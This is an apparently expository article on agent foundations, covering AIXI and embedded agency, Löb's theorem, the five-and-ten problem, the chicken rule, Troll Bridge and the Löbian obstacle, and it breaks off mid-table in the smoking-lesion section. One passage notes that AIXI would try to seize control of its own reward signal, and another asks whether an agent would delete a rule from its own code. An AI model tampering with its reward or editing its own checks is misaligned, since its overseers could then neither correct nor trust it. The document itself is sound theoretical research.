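# Perfect self-knowledge and perfect prediction in agent foundations, and theories that do without them

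## Which idealising assumptions does agent foundations make, and why?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to be an agent: to hold beliefs, pursue goals, make choices, and trust other agents or one's later self. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a written conversation between Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, who are interested in the field's growth, describes it roughly as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend). It distinguishes this broad field from an older core that draws mainly on decision theory and logic. That core took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written there, lists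 among the core's problems realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about agents cleverer than oneself).

The older literature on agent foundations includes agents that can read their own source code, predictors that never err, and reasoners that already know every theorem. Nobody claims that these exist, but researchers disagree about whether assuming them is a harmless simplification or changes the problem. The answer probably differs from one assumption to another.

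### Beliefs, choices and the ideal agent

In most of these models, an agent repeatedly acts on an environment and then receives an observation and perhaps a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations. Its hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world that it considers, and its prior gives each of them a probability before any evidence. The agent then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A description that the prior leaves out therefore has probability zero whatever the agent observes.

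An agent needs a rule for choosing as well as beliefs, and several such rules compete. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is treated as evidence about the world. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, it follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, it chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a copy of the agent. CDT and EDT usually lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different choices when something in the world resembles the agent or predicts what it will do. This happens in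 Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a large prize in a box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller prize alone.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains updatelessness with a card game. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing when she draws one, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is fifty cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses twenty-five cents every time. UDT recommends never showing, even when Alice already holds a low card and would lose nothing by showing it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires an earlier self able to foresee every situation that could arise,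 which an agent that keeps thinking of new possibilities does not have.

The standard ideal agent in this literature is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. Its beliefs come from the Solomonoff prior, which weights each program for a universal computer (one that can run any program) by the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. AIXI treats every program as a possible environment that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. At each step it discards the programs that are inconsistent with its history, weights the rest by length, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

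Predictions made in this way can be only a limited amount worse than those of any hypothesis in the prior, even if none of the hypotheses is true. If the prior gives hypothesis h the probability π(h), then the agent's probability for any run of evidence e is at least π(h)·h(e), because h contributes that much to the sum. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total predictive loss exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)). For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024, the difference is at most ten bits, however long the run.

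Much else does require the true description of the world to be in the hypothesis class, an assumption called realizability. Without it, Demski and Garrabrant write, the agent's probabilities can swing between hypotheses forever and may not match frequencies, and its estimates of something as simple as an average can be arbitrarily bad. They add that the existing results on how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realizability. One of these results is close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. Another is that a variant of AIXI that randomises some of its actions approaches optimal behaviour in any environment that a randomised program could produce.

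### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast this ideal with a real agent. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which is a function from his button presses to the pixels on the screen. He can hold in his mind every game it might be, in full, and work out what each would do. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain. AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei.

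Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to improve. She has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these differences are connected. For instance, a world much bigger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear which actions count as hers. Her choice is also a fact about the environment. Since she will take only one action, it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the alternatives.

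Turning AIXI into Emmy takes more than a small repair. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypothesis class leaves out any world that contains it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the obvious fix, called joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so that the agent also predicts its own actions. One of its examples is a very simple environment in which the reward, 0 or 1, equals the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives goes to zero, while under the usual AIXI prior that probability stays above a fixed positive number.

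The failure has been proved only for actions chosen by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them for itself. They also show that the agent can learn deterministic environments if its prior, whose probabilities can add up to less than one, is rescaled. They prefer to use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. This puts the agent on the same level of computability as the environments it considers. The need is greater with several agents, where the grain-of-truth problem is how each can give some positive probability to what the others really do.

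### What fits inside an agent's head

Emmy's memory is too small to distinguish every possible state of the world. If her memory has n bits and the rest of the world has m more, her memory can be in 2^n states and the world in 2^(n+m). Some different states of the world must therefore leave her memory in the same state, and no model stored there can tell them apart. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* says, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A complete explicit model, with an entry for every part of the world, would also need an entry for every part of the model.

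Even an agent with enough room to store a complete model of its world can fail to model it accurately, because the world can react to the model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and build the road so as to make the map wrong, whatever its size.

The word "explicit" matters in the first argument, though, because a short description can specify a large world. MIRI notes that an agent smaller than the universe might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Its only uncertainty would then be logical, about facts that already follow from what it knows. An ordinary Bayesian cannot have this kind of uncertainty, because a probability distribution assigns probability one to every logical truth.

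Source code is another short description, and a program really can contain a full description of its own code. This sounds impossible, since the description would have to include the description, and so on. The way out is quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine: store a template once and use it twice, first as instructions and then as data. In the programming language Python two lines are enough:

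```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is an exact copy of the two-line program. Instead of printing this text, a program can pass it to another routine, which might search for proofs about it or compare it with another program's code. Demski and Garrabrant rely on this technique when they write down an agent and a universe that refer to each other.

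A program can obtain its own text without knowing what the text will do. It cannot in general find out by simulating itself, because a program whose first step is to run a copy of itself to the end never reaches its second step. So knowing one's code and knowing one's choice are separate assumptions. Logical omniscience connects them. An agent that knows its code and the result of every computation also knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up omniscience does not remove the difficulty, since a limited reasoner may also find out what it will do. Their standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can prove things about itself may end up taking a five-dollar bill over a ten.

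### Bounded and embedded

Real agents are both bounded (short of time and memory) and embedded (part of the world they act in), so the two properties are easy to confuse. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was bounded because it could search only a small fraction of the possible continuations. It was not embedded, at least in its chess, because the computer was not part of the game it reasoned about and no legal move could damage its circuits.

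In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers the opposite, hypothetical case of an embedded agent with unlimited computation, and asks how it ought to act. In an example borrowed from Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them. More computing power would not help. Wyeth proposes self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with everything else, so it can learn that it won't carry out its plans in certain rooms. It uses a reflective oracle, which also lets its hypotheses cover the agent's own probabilities.

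Wyeth is unsure whether his question is well posed. Any agent inside a universe with finite computing power is itself bounded, so a theory of unbounded embedded agents may be what he calls a "theory of nothing". One could treat the unbounded agent as a limit of bounded ones, but the answer might then depend on how fast the agent's resources grow relative to those of its surroundings. Still, the irradiated robot's problem comes from a leak in the boundary between agent and world, which one can study without deciding how much computing power the robot has.

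### The assumptions side by side

A single model often makes several of the following assumptions at once.

| Assumption | What it says | Where it appears | Why a real agent violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one's own code | The agent has the exact text of the program it runs | The agent in the five-and-ten problem, in Demski and Garrabrant | People have no such text, and faults or self-modification can make a machine's stored copy wrong |
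| Knowledge of one's own beliefs | The agent can find the exact probability it gives to any claim | Self-reflective AIXI, in Wyeth, whose oracle covers its own probabilities | Consulting a belief takes time and thought, and may change the belief |
| Knowledge of one's own choice | The agent is certain what it will do before it does it | A logically omniscient Bayesian that knows its own code, in Demski and Garrabrant | The agent may have to finish deciding in order to find out, and a fault can still upset the result |
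| Perfect predictors | Some other party's forecast of the agent's choice is always right | The exact copy in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a game between two identical programs, in Demski and Garrabrant | Predictors have partial information and limited time, and an agent that hears the forecast may do the opposite |
| A known program for the world | The agent has the full rules that lead from acts to outcomes | The universe of the five-and-ten problem, a program of a few lines | Real agents infer the rules from limited observation |
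| Logical omniscience | The agent knows every consequence of what it knows | Agents with reflective oracles, as MIRI describes them, and Bayesian agents generally | Calculations take time, and there is no end of them |
| Realizability | The true description of the world is in the hypothesis class | The optimality results for AIXI's actions | The world contains the agent and is larger than it |
| A clean boundary | World and agent affect each other only through observations, rewards and actions | AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it | Heat, radiation, drugs and other programs reach the agent's workings directly |

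Unlimited computing power would bring an agent much closer to logical omniscience, but it would not tell the agent which program the world runs or separate the agent from its environment. The article *Unbounded analysis* likewise distinguishes unlimited computation from "unrealism", under which it lists perfect knowledge of the environment, the ability to simulate it in full, an environment that pauses until the agent acts, and a clean boundary between the two.

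### What the idealisations are for

Commenters on Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott's dialogue disagreed about these assumptions. One compared agent foundations to non-Euclidean geometry, saying that it studies "a strange alternate world" with perfect predictors and agents that know their own source code and the universe's. This commenter did not consider that world an abstraction of ours, but thought surprisingly many features of real decisions had counterparts there. They found the subject worth pursuing for its own sake and were unsure whether it should be tied to AI risk at all. Another replied that all modelling idealises, and that the present models are so ideal only because the mathematics is young. Introductory mechanics also begins with idealisations, such as frictionless surfaces, but is still about our universe. The description of the field was also disputed, on the grounds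 that only some of its work makes such assumptions and that a major goal is to find theories that do not rely on them.

We can test the comparison with friction. In mechanics, adding a little friction to the equations and then letting it shrink to zero recovers the frictionless result. If an idealisation about agents works the same way, the right choice when facing a predictor should approach the right choice when facing a perfect one as the predictor's accuracy approaches perfection, and the same should hold for self-knowledge. If the conclusion jumps at the ideal point, the geometer's comparison fits better. The answer may differ between rows of the table.

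Experiments may be of limited help in settling this. The essay *Agent foundations* compares the field to computer science, whose subject does not depend on what a computer is built from, and treats an ordinary life among agents, plus long discussion with other researchers, as enough real-world information. If so, researchers have to do most of the checking mathematically.

Demski and Garrabrant study agents that know their own actions because this case exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are. The confusion is there even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money. Their reason is not a worry that future machines will run into trouble by inferring their own actions.

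The argument for solving a problem first with unlimited computation is usually illustrated with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game, though it would need an impossibly large computer. It was another 47 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion. *Unbounded analysis* concludes that someone who can't write a program even for an unlimited computer is still confused about what the program has to do.

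MIRI turned this into a way of finding research problems by asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler. Its example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. A brute-force method exists for a different task, maximising a score that comes out of an indestructible box. The machine tries every program up to some size as a theory of the box, keeps those that fit the evidence, and uses them to predict which actions lead to high scores. To make diamond, it would also have to look inside the theories, find whatever stands for carbon atoms, and keep track of them even after learning that atoms have parts. MIRI's researchers did not know how to write that program for a computer of any size. Exact definitions also make criticism harder to dismiss, as *Unbounded analysis* illustrates with AIXI. Critics could show that AIXI would try to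 seize control of its own reward signal, and because AIXI was formally defined, nobody could reply that its designer had meant something else.

However, assuming unlimited computation may remove the problem one set out to explain. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor and has to decide whether to trust it. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the decision is easy, because the agent can see what the successor would do. But an exact simulator has to be larger than what it simulates, so this agent can only approve successors weaker than itself, and the original problem was about agents that improve. The article recommends identifying what the easy solution left out and adding it to the requirements. In this example, the added requirement is that the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing its every action.

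MIRI concedes in *Embedded World-Models* that what makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike what it was meant to explain. Wyeth, a self-described AIXI enthusiast, reached a similar view. He had hoped to get around the problem by designing an AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a slower, bounded reasoner. He gave up the idea because an agent with AIXI's resources has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so a theory of such an agent will not explain when to use one.

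The chess example does not answer this objection. Shannon's search tree carried over to real computers because practical programs could search a smaller tree and estimate the value of the positions where they stopped. A theory of self-knowledge may not scale down as well. Assuming unlimited computation removes distractions when studying why an agent's code can be corrupted, or how an agent could find diamond inside its own model of the world, because those problems remain under the assumption. But the same assumption eliminates the problem of how to think well when there is not enough time to think.

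## What goes wrong when an agent can prove facts about its own action?

An agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill should take the ten. Researchers have specified agents that have the exact source code of themselves and their world, make no logical mistakes, and still take the five. They do so because of what they can prove about themselves from that code.

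### Agents that act on proofs

The agent is a program A that returns an action, and the world is a program U that runs A and returns a payoff. A has the source code of both programs, which quining makes possible. A reasons in a formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic is enough because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so "program A returns 5" and "this sentence has a proof" can be written as statements about numbers.

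The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", where A() is the output of the agent's program A and U() is the resulting payoff, and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the precise version of this design to Vladimir Slepnev, who wanted a formal model of updateless decision theory. The design is attractive because the agent doesn't need to be told where in the world it is. If U runs A twice, once to predict it and once to pay it, then anything that follows from "A() = a" takes both runs into account.

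For the two bills, Demski and Garrabrant use a slightly lopsided version:

```
A():  search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
      if the search finds one with x > y:   return 5
      otherwise:                            return 10

U():  if A() = 10:   return 10
      if A() = 5:    return 5
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the search runs for long enough, A always returns 5. This is surprising because the ten is worth more, so one would expect the search to fail and A to fall back on returning 10.

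### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system is sound if it proves only truths. For such a system, "if P is provable, then P" is true for every sentence P, but Löb showed that the system proves this only when it also proves P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability, much as a quine refers to its own text. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P", and suppose the system already proves "if P is provable, then P". The system can then prove P as follows.

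1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what L is.
2. Whenever a sentence is provable, the system can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. So "L is provable" is provable.
3. Putting these together, P is provable, and therefore, by the starting assumption, P is true.
4. So if L is provable, then P. But this is L, and the system has just proved it.
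5. Since L is provable, P follows.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem. LaVictoire explains that the theorem comes up so often in this field because it illustrates the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### Why the agent takes the five

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The first half is obviously true, but the second looks false.

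1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach.
2. A then finds a proof with x > y (here x is 5 and y is 0), so A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10. The second half of P is a conditional whose "if" part is false, which makes it true as well.
5. So P is true, if it has a proof.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the text of the two programs, so A's own formal system can carry them out. The system proves "if P is provable, then P".
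7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. A finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but A stops searching after a while. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for limited proof searches.

Step 4 is valid, although it seems wrong, because in logic "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Since A never returns 10, every statement of the form "if A() = 10 then Y" is true, including "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000,000". So the agent does not believe anything false. Its mistake is to use these conditionals to compare an act it will perform with one it won't, and they are useless for that comparison. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious.

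An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a form of the same problem. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by conditioning on it, which requires dividing by the act's probability. If the agent already knows that it won't take the ten, that probability is zero and the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

More intelligence doesn't help. A longer search only makes A more likely to reach the proof, and a stronger formal system that includes the old one still proves P. Experience won't correct the agent either, because it takes the five every time and receives five dollars, which is consistent with P, and it never finds out what happens when it takes the ten.

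People seem to avoid this problem. Someone who is sure to take the ten might think, absurdly, "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but the thought does no harm because it counts against the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and it keeps the agent from ever choosing that option.

### Changing how the agent searches

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is rigged, because it returns 5 if it finds the proof it is looking for and 10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about the utility of each action, and take the better action. Its choice would then depend on which proofs it found first. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the proofs that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10 follow directly from the two lines of U.

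That success is fragile. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long, pointless computation to the branch of the world program that yields 10. Any non-spurious proof about that branch has to work through the computation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it relies on the agent never reaching that branch, and so may be much shorter. The same post describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. Checking doesn't protect the agent, because the other program can use Löb's theorem to supply a valid proof that makes the agent take the five.

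A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggested that the agent could recognise spurious proofs by discarding a conditional if the quickest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev answered that someone could tweak the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on details of the proof system that nobody knows how to discuss in general.

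Benson-Tilsen identifies knowledge of the search order as the harmful piece of self-knowledge. Suppose the agent, A, tests possible payoffs one at a time for each action and records the first that it can prove. It happens to test 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If it is provable that A won't take the ten, then "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is provable too. The agent finds this proof first, records 0 for the ten, and takes the five. So if it is provable that A won't take the ten, A won't take it. Because this implication is itself provable, it follows by Löb's theorem that A provably won't take the ten. An agent that didn't know its own search order could not infer from the existence of a proof that it would find that proof.

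A cruder fix is to ask what payoff U would return if A were replaced with another program. Benson-Tilsen grants that this gives correct answers in his setting, but he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Replacing the agent requires somebody to have already marked every place where it occurs, and finding those places is a large part of the problem for an embedded agent.

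### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule under which the agent first checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it can, it takes the action at once. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Under it, a sound proof system can never prove that the agent won't take an action, because the agent would then take that action and make the proven statement false.

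Slepnev built the rule into an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops. The agent uses it to find out whether a sentence has a proof of any length. The agent first plays chicken, then finds a provable payoff for each action, then takes the action with the best payoff.

With the two bills, the system proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U. If it also proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", it would have proved that A doesn't return 10, because U can't return both values. By the chicken rule A would then return 10, making that conclusion false. A sound system therefore proves only the first conditional, and the agent takes the ten. The same argument works in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, where U fills the large box by running A. The agent proves that taking only that box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000, and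 it proves no other payoff for either action.

Benson-Tilsen found that, for his class of agents, only one search strategy guarantees the best result when the designer knows nothing more than which actions and payoffs are possible. For every action, the agent must begin by testing either the highest possible payoff or an imaginary payoff above all the real ones. The agent can prove that an action yields the imaginary payoff only by proving that it won't take that action. An agent that takes the action if it finds such a proof is therefore playing chicken.

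The rule has several drawbacks. No computer program can implement the oracle. Earlier versions avoided needing one by limiting the length of proofs, but Slepnev disliked this because nothing in the problem determines what the limit should be. His algorithm also gives no answer if there is an action for which the agent can't prove any payoff. An agent that sabotages its own self-knowledge is also somewhat unattractive, and Benson-Tilsen points out that it isn't clear whether such an agent would delete the rule from its own code if it could.

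He also doubts that the rule carries over well to probabilities. The obvious translation is for the agent to take any action at once if it assigns that action probability zero. Under at least one way of assigning probabilities to mathematical theories, the action may then get an infinitesimal probability, which is hardly better than zero. He takes his result as slight evidence that a logically omniscient agent can't avoid crippling its self-knowledge, and as a reason to work on agents that aren't logically omniscient.

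### Acting at random

A cruder way to keep an agent from knowing its choice is to have it occasionally act at random. This method comes from machine learning, where it is called ε-exploration, after the small probability ε of exploring. Suppose the agent flips a coin to choose between the bills on 2% of rounds. Over a thousand rounds, it takes the ten about ten times, even if it is convinced that it shouldn't, and receives ten dollars each time. Once it has learned to take the ten, the occasional random five costs it about five cents a round.

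The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploring rounds as a special case, learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds, and go on proving things about ordinary rounds as before. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule much like the chicken rule, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

Exploration needs many similar rounds, and it can also teach the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft may well benefit the explorer, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a freak event is worth punishing. But if the explorer stole habitually, the interviewer would see that in the code and hire somebody else. The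 explorer's random thefts therefore don't show it what would happen if it made stealing a habit.

A commenter proposed random actions as a repair for Slepnev's agent. Slepnev replied that the different copies of the agent would have to make correlated random choices, which he thought unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem from Sam Eisenstat in which these repairs work against the agent. The agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or wade through the stream for 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

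The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff. This gives it a chicken rule, because a proof that it won't cross would also prove that crossing has the maximum payoff, so the agent would cross. It handles the five-and-ten problem correctly. Now let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing pays 10, or at least 0.
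3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can confirm this by following the agent's code. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The agent finds this proof, finds another that the stream pays 0, and gets its feet wet.

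Staying off the bridge is reasonable for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed. It ought to be unsure. It also reasons as though crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that uses probabilities does make an outright mistake. Suppose it gives probability zero to anything it can refute, takes any action that has probability zero, and otherwise maximises its expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge if the zero-probability rule is what makes the agent cross. Almost the same argument applies. If C were provable, crossing would look worse than wading, so the agent would cross only because of the zero-probability rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. The agent therefore concludes that crossing means −10, whatever probability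 it gives to its logic being unsound.

The size of the loss hardly matters. If the explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a point, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 99.99999% sure of being blown up. The agent still refuses, because it has "proved" that it would be blown up if it crossed.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can also count a random crossing as crossing for a dumb reason. Demski defends this broader condition by arguing that exploration and the chicken rule belong to one family. Under the chicken rule, an agent does whatever it can prove it won't do. One can replace the proof with a probability of zero, then with any probability below ε, and finally replace the agent's own probabilities with dice, which gives random exploration. He also considers an exploring agent built on a logical inductor, which assigns changing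 probabilities to mathematical claims as it computes. That agent may cross safely for many rounds, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

An agent that learns by trial and error and doesn't reason logically can also fail if it crosses only at random and the troll punishes every crossing. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses and keeps crossing, whereas the logical agent ends up refusing to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

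One commenter on *Troll Bridge* disputed that the agent is being foolish and gave its reasoning a saner wording: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four but decides against it, reasoning that only bad players put their queens in danger and that a bad player would bungle the mate. When questioned, he conceded that expecting more bad moves is sensible if there is independent evidence that the player makes this move on bad days. He said the reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad solely because of the blunders that are supposed to follow it.

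The concession helps the agent that needs proofs, which has its own reason to think crossing is dangerous, but not the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed as a calculated risk and had no prior reason to think crossing dumb. I think the best diagnosis is another commenter's suggestion that the agent's conditionals are right for an observer who sees it step onto the bridge but wrong for the agent while it is deciding.

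Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents need the chicken rule to avoid being misled by spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents that use the rule fail Troll Bridge. The problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will remain vulnerable to it. Otherwise, researchers need another account of what "if I did this" means when the agent won't do it.

### Can an agent be certain of its own hardware?

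All of this assumes that the agent is certain what program it is, and no physical machine should be. Even with a perfect copy of its source code, it can't be sure that its circuits will execute the code correctly, so it can't strictly prove what it will do. Every action therefore keeps a nonzero probability, and the agent can condition on any of them without dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. A little uncertainty does give the agent an answer to "what if I took the other action?", but the answer may not be sensible.

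Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray might damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent but −100 to a damaged one. Let q be the probability that the agent goes right because of damage, and r the probability that it goes right while in working order. If it learns that it has gone right, the probability that it is damaged is q/(q + r). If the agent never goes right while working, r is 0 and this probability is 1 for any q above 0. The agent therefore expects −100 from going right, so it goes left and r stays at 0.

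Making cosmic rays rarer changes nothing, because q cancels out. Having a working agent sometimes go right would help. If q is one in a billion and r is one in a million, the chance of damage falls to about 0.1%, and going right is worth about 9.9. So random exploration can fix this case if the agent explores much more often than it breaks down, but it also brings back the security guard's problem.

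The objection is right that a real machine won't have a theorem about its next action, but part of the difficulty remains without one. If an agent judges each action by the worlds in which it takes that action, it will judge an action it hardly ever takes by very strange worlds.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Exact self-knowledge fails in another way when an agent has to rely on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Suppose a system could prove that it is consistent, and so that it has no proof of 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This derivation appears in a discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. Such a system also can't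 prove its own soundness, which is a stronger claim. According to an article in *Inference*, every instance of "if A is provable, then A" is true if the axioms are sound, but the system can prove only those instances for which it can prove A.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that is faster and better informed but uses the same policy and axioms. The agent can prove that the successor will take only actions the successor has proved safe. To approve the successor, it must also infer "this action is safe" from "there is a proof that this action is safe". It can't make this inference in general. It can do so for actions it can already prove safe, but then it has to do the successor's reasoning in advance.

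This Gödelian difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) describes how it arises in the most straightforward formalisation of "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents that approve others in turn. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up the same difficulty in their 2015 work on Vingean reflection.

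The agent could build a successor with weaker axioms that it can prove sound. But that successor would have to build a still weaker one, so each generation would lose some reasoning power. Alternatively, the agent could check its successor using stronger axioms than the successor has, but it would then have no proof that those stronger axioms are sound. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* (2026), one writer's notes on the subject, describes the endless regress that results, in which proving each set of axioms sound requires a stronger set.

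An agent might partly avoid the obstacle by using probabilities, trusting its successor to a high degree without proving that it is right. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky warned that his group's work on this approach did not resolve the obstacle. The work still needed a version that a computer could run and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent using it. The obstacle was a major concern at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016, according to tentative dates on the wiki page *Löb's theorem*. It became much less important after researchers invented logical inductors, which can come to trust their own later beliefs without proving them sound. For agents that require proof, *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* lists only partial responses as of 2026.

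## How much does an agent have to know about its own beliefs and choices?

Proof-based agents take the five-dollar bill because they can deduce too much about what they will do. Philosophers worried earlier about agents that have no source code to read and know too little about their own motives. Such an agent can see its own choice as a symptom of something it can't change.

### The smoking lesion

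Suppose that smoking is harmless, but some people are born with a lesion that causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. Should someone who would enjoy smoking smoke? This is the standard example, though the article *smoking lesion* calls the usual statement of the problem needlessly confusing, and readers do have to set aside what they know about real cigarettes.

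In a numerical example, 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. The urge affects 90% of the people with the lesion and 10% of the others. Of the people with the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it.

| | With the lesion | Without it | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Urge, abstains | 90 | 10 | 90% |
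| No urge, smokes | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| No urge, abstains | 40 | 360 | 10% |

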